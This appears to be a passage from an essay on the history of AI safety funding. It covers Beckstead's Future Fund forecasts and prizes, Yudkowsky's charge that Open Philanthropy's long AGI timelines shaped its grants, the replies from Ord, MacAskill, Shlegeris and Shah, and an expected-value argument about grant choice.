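| Extinction or a drastically worse future through loss of control, if AGI comes by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

An entrant who moved the first or third estimate below 3% or above 75% would receive $1.5 million. A panel of superforecasters would check the judges' decisions, since entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake. FTX went bankrupt six weeks before the deadline. Beckstead, who had resigned by then, added a note that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

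Beckstead and colleagues defined AGI as computer programs that could do any job a person can do, for $25 an hour or less, or any AI that brought about a comparably profound change. According to a footnote, the probabilities were Beckstead's own and not necessarily those of the rest of the team or the fund's donors. They are evidence of what Beckstead, who ran the fund, believed, but Bankman-Fried may not have agreed.

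Beckstead gave no median, but he described his forecast in enough detail to calculate one. He thought the annual chance of AGI was about twice as high at the start of the period as in 2100, with a long tail afterwards.

1. Call the yearly chance in 2100 *h*. If the yearly chance falls in a straight line from 2*h* to *h* over 77 years, its average is 1.5*h*.
2. The total by 2100 is 60%, so 1.5 × *h* × 77 = 60%. This makes *h* about 0.52% a year, and the starting rate about 1.04%.
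3. Adding up the yearly chances gives about 20% by 2043, which matches his published figure. The total reaches 13% by 2036 and 50% in the early 2080s.

The next table compares this with Cotra's forecasts. The 2043 figures for her are linear interpolations between the probabilities she gave for other years.

| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2043 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, TAI, 2020 | 15% | About 33% | About 2050 |
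| Cotra, TAI, August 2022 | 35% | About 53% | About 2040 |
| Beckstead, AGI, September 2022 | About 13% | 20% | Early 2080s |

Different definitions may account for part of the four-decade gap, but probably not all of it. Cotra was forecasting software that could make the economy grow ten times faster, and by 2022 she thought automating AI research might be enough to do that. Beckstead was forecasting AI that could replace nearly all human labour, which could take longer to build. But he also counted narrower systems with equally large effects, so his milestone was not much harder to reach than hers.

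The head of the newest large funder expected powerful AI later than Cotra had in 2020. He mentioned that her updated timelines were shorter than her earlier ones, but he did not adopt them. Progress in deep learning had impressed him enough that he would not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but he had found no argument for such early dates strong enough to move him far. He had long believed that computers would eventually match brains and that AGI had a real chance of arriving within 20 years.

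Beckstead and colleagues called AI one of their top funding priorities based on a 20% chance by 2043. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that short timelines created the new funders, if "short" means a median within a couple of decades. Their reasoning resembles that in Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, which he published six years before Cotra revised hers.

The prizes also indicate how large a change in belief would have mattered. Raising the chance of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 45% would have multiplied the odds by about 3.3, and Cotra had just multiplied her odds of TAI by 2036 by about three. Beckstead and colleagues expected better answers to affect how they allocated hundreds of millions of dollars, so a revision about as large as Cotra's could have changed the Future Fund's plans if its staff had accepted it. Cotra, however, thought her revision would not affect Open Philanthropy's spending.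 There was no prize for raising the 2100 estimate, perhaps because greater confidence about the end of the century would not have changed what the fund did next.

### Yudkowsky's charge

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky argued that long timelines had controlled AI safety funding until ChatGPT's release. He accused Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism, particularly at Oxford, of expecting powerful AI too late, underestimating the chance that it would be disastrous, and promoting these beliefs at the expense of better ones.

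On timelines, he mainly cited Cotra's 2020 forecast. On risk, he cited her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that both were representative of the organization's views, and that such views would determine MIRI's chances of a grant.

Yudkowsky asked for evidence that would prove him wrong. He wanted to see that, before ChatGPT, someone with a median timeline under 30 years, or who put the chance of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had used its reputation to promote such views. Evidence that it tolerated dissent would not persuade him, and neither would its public acceptance of a 10% chance by 2036. He compared that acceptance to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship conceding a 10% chance that it will sink within the next week, while someone else tries to get the passengers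 into lifeboats.

He was hardly neutral, since he co-founded MIRI, which received none of Open Philanthropy's AI awards in 2022. But he described himself as an outsider to Open Philanthropy's decisions. He had been making the accusation in private, and posted it so that people with better information could correct him.

Matthew Barnett, the forecaster whose median was 2047 in December 2022, objected that Yudkowsky had treated a forecast of TAI as one of AGI. Cotra's standard for TAI implied that the world economy would grow 20% to 30% a year. Barnett's own median for growth that fast was around 2045, so he considered her 2050 date reasonable. This is a good defence of Cotra's forecast, but it doesn't show whether the forecast determined anyone's grants.

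Karnofsky and Beckstead were the two people best placed to provide a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim about timelines in 2022, but both had medians more than 30 years away. Karnofsky was handling Open Philanthropy's larger technical grants, and he had put the chance of TAI at about 50% by 2060. Beckstead had managed its technical team before he ran the Future Fund, and his forecast implies a median in the early 2080s. On risk, Beckstead's published 15% exceeds Yudkowsky's threshold, although it assumes that AGI arrives by 2070 and includes outcomes short of extinction. Yudkowsky was therefore largely right about these funders' medians, but this does not establish his claim that the medians determined what they funded.

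### Oxford's timelines in 2017

The philosopher Toby Ord answered the part of the charge about Oxford with records from 2017. That year he had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre, to draw probability curves for when AGI would arrive, without seeing one another's. In his reply to Yudkowsky he listed the eight medians: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

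The median of these is 2034, 17 years after the exercise, and leaving out any one person's answer would not change it. The average is about 2041, because two people gave much later dates. In 2017, three years before GPT-3, six of the eight already thought AGI was more likely than not by 2035.

The participants recorded these figures at the time, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit later events. But the figures don't show what funders thought, because the institute studied AI risk and did not distribute Open Philanthropy's money. The timing of the exercise may also matter, since a similar one in 2019 might have produced later dates. In the same discussion, William MacAskill, who later joined the Future Fund's team, referred to "the Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017". He remembered a couple of leading AI safety researchers arguing for five-year timelines, at a time when DeepMind's game-playing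 systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero had already alarmed people.

MacAskill recalled that many other people in 2017, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, had timelines of 10 to 20 years. His impression was that people around the organisation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. This fits the account of the confidential 2018 talk at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously. But Yudkowsky remembered that leaders who disagreed with Cotra's forecast usually expected AI later. Both recollections could be right if the advisers had shorter timelines than the people who approved grants.

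MacAskill called his account subjective and admitted that his view of timelines at the time had been wrong, which makes him more credible than someone who remembers having been right. He still remembered Ord's 2017 median as 15 years away, when according to Ord's records it was 17. The error is small, but someone who now knows how fast AI has progressed is likely to err in that direction.

### How a 10% chance can decide a grant

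On the LessWrong forum, others argued that Open Philanthropy's median timeline was mostly irrelevant to its grants. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, apparently Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work on scenarios with shorter timelines and greater danger than Yudkowsky's thresholds. Many staff had medians under 30 years, he wrote, and many thought they could most influence early scenarios. He thought their grants would have been very different if they had simply done whatever was best assuming that AI was more than 30 years away and the risk was under 10%.

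Another commenter, apparently Rohin Shah, had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with Open Philanthropy's support. He agreed that if the organisation had a view at all around 2020, it was a median timeline of about 30 years and roughly a 10% chance of ruin. But he thought this made little difference to its technical research grants, because grantmakers nearly always prefer to act on scenarios in which AI arrives early.

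A simple example shows how this works. Suppose a funder can pay for research on today's neural networks or for a programme that introduces school students to AI safety. If TAI arrives by 2036, the research does 100 units of good and the school programme does none, because its students are still too young to help. If TAI arrives later, the research does 5 units, since its methods will be out of date, and the school programme does 10. The expected value of each project is its value in the two cases, weighted by their probabilities:

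| Chance of TAI by 2036 | Research | School programme |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 14.5 | 9.0 |
| 15% | 19.3 | 8.5 |
| 35% | 38.3 | 6.5 |

The research is the better choice whenever the chance of early arrival is above about 5%. A funder with a 10% chance by 2036 and a median of 2060 should therefore make the same choice as one with a 35% chance and a median of 2040. Moving from 15% to 35%, as Cotra did, doubles the value of the research without changing which project is better. This is a reason to spend more, which is what she said should happen in theory.

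The result depends on how much more good the research does if AI comes early, and supporters of this approach expect the difference to be large. If AI arrives soon, few other people will have worked on the problem, and the systems will resemble today's. If it arrives late, other researchers will have decades to work on the problem, with better models to study. But early arrival could also leave too little time for the research to help much. If the research then did only 20 units of good, it would be the better choice only when the chance of early arrival was above 20%, and Cotra's revision would have changed the funder's decision.

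So a grant for work on early scenarios is weak evidence of the funder's median timeline. Shlegeris's account of where the money went could be correct even if every grantmaker expected AI after 2050. For the same reason, Yudkowsky cannot infer from a 2050 median that Open Philanthropy was funding work for the 2050s. The written evidence favours Shlegeris. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate had already led him to rank AI risk higher, and the 2021 request for research on large neural networks is consistent with preparing for AI that might arrive soon.

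Shlegeris acknowledged that he had given evidence for only some of his claims. He and Shah also had reasons to think well of Open Philanthropy, which gave Redwood about $20 million in 2021 and 2022 and had funded Shah's research centre. Shah's agreement that Open Philanthropy's median timeline was about 30 years is more convincing than his praise for its judgement, because the agreement supports Yudkowsky's case.

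### Grantees and the funder's beliefs

Yudkowsky did not accept this defence in the LessWrong discussion. He argued that a funder that thinks disaster is distant and unlikely, and pays for research just in case, tends to get papers that do more harm than good. He expected such a funder to choose people who shared its outlook, and researchers to know which conclusions would keep them funded. On this view, a funder's median timeline can shape the field even when it does not determine which scenario a grant is for.

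Shah had seen Open Philanthropy try to avoid influencing its grantees' beliefs. He once asked a staff member for an opinion, and the person refused to give it in case grantees adjusted their beliefs to match, which he found frustrating. He conceded that some people deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy anyway, but attributed this more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money. Yudkowsky, by contrast, remembered staff telling him which views MIRI would have to address. Different employees may have treated grantees differently, and MIRI was an unusually difficult case.

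MIRI's case may also have had more to do with reputation than timelines. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion, whose name is unknown, had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility. According to this person, Open Philanthropy said in a grant write-up that it had considered giving MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and chose the lowest figure because of the signal a larger grant would send. The claims about academics and credibility are rumour. If the account of the write-up is accurate, Open Philanthropy had a reason to limit its support that did not depend on when AI would arrive.

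### The dating of Davidson's model

The dispute also produced evidence that Tom Davidson's model of how quickly AI progress might accelerate predated ChatGPT, although he published it two months after ChatGPT's release. The publication date could make a critic suspect that Open Philanthropy had waited until short timelines were respectable. Shah reasoned that the basic argument must have been much older, because the organisation's large investigations took more than a year and ended with a long round of expert review. The engineer who dated Davidson's working spreadsheet to December 2021 supported this, and added that an almost final report was ready well before ChatGPT appeared.

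Shah also argued that if Open Philanthropy had been suppressing the report, its leaders would have had two months to notice that opinion had shifted, change their policy, tell the staff, and get a long technical document finished and approved. He thought this was far too fast for the slow and cautious bureaucracy that critics described.

Although the engineer's account is a recollection, it concerns a specific piece of work he knew about directly, so it is better evidence than a general impression of what people believed. It shows that someone at Open Philanthropy was working on reasons for faster progress at least eight months before Cotra published her revision. Her fourth reason for earlier dates drew on that work. The published model had a median of 2043, seven years earlier than her original median, although the 2021 spreadsheet may have given a different date.

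The dates do not show that the model influenced any grants. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had made its second award to the think tank CSET and its first to Redwood, and had published its request for work on deep learning. The model could have influenced its 2022 awards, but nobody in the dispute reported that it did. The model also does not meet Yudkowsky's test, because Davidson was building a forecast, not approving grants.

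Davidson's other work at Open Philanthropy shows how hard it is to identify an institutional view. In 2021 he published a forecast based on the general record of research projects instead of estimates of computation. Its central estimate, which Beckstead later cited, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, about half of Cotra's 15% for TAI. Within two years, Davidson had produced one forecast with later dates than Cotra's and another with earlier ones, and either could support a claim about what Open Philanthropy believed.

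### The funder's later judgement of itself

Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* quotes Karnofsky's 2016 estimate and describes both it and the early grants as "very prescient in hindsight". In the same review, Open Philanthropy admitted that "we were slow to act" on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. Coefficient Giving, still using its old name of Open Philanthropy, repeated the admission in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* in October 2025, by which time it was trying to catch up.

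These statements are compatible, because a funder can recognise early that AI might arrive soon and still take years to increase its grants. The October article was an appeal to other donors, who had more reason to give if the largest funder had missed good opportunities. But that funder had first admitted its slowness elsewhere, which makes the admission more credible. The funder did not specify when the delay began, but the admission concerns the value of research that better models made possible. A funder could accept that this research was valuable without changing its timeline.
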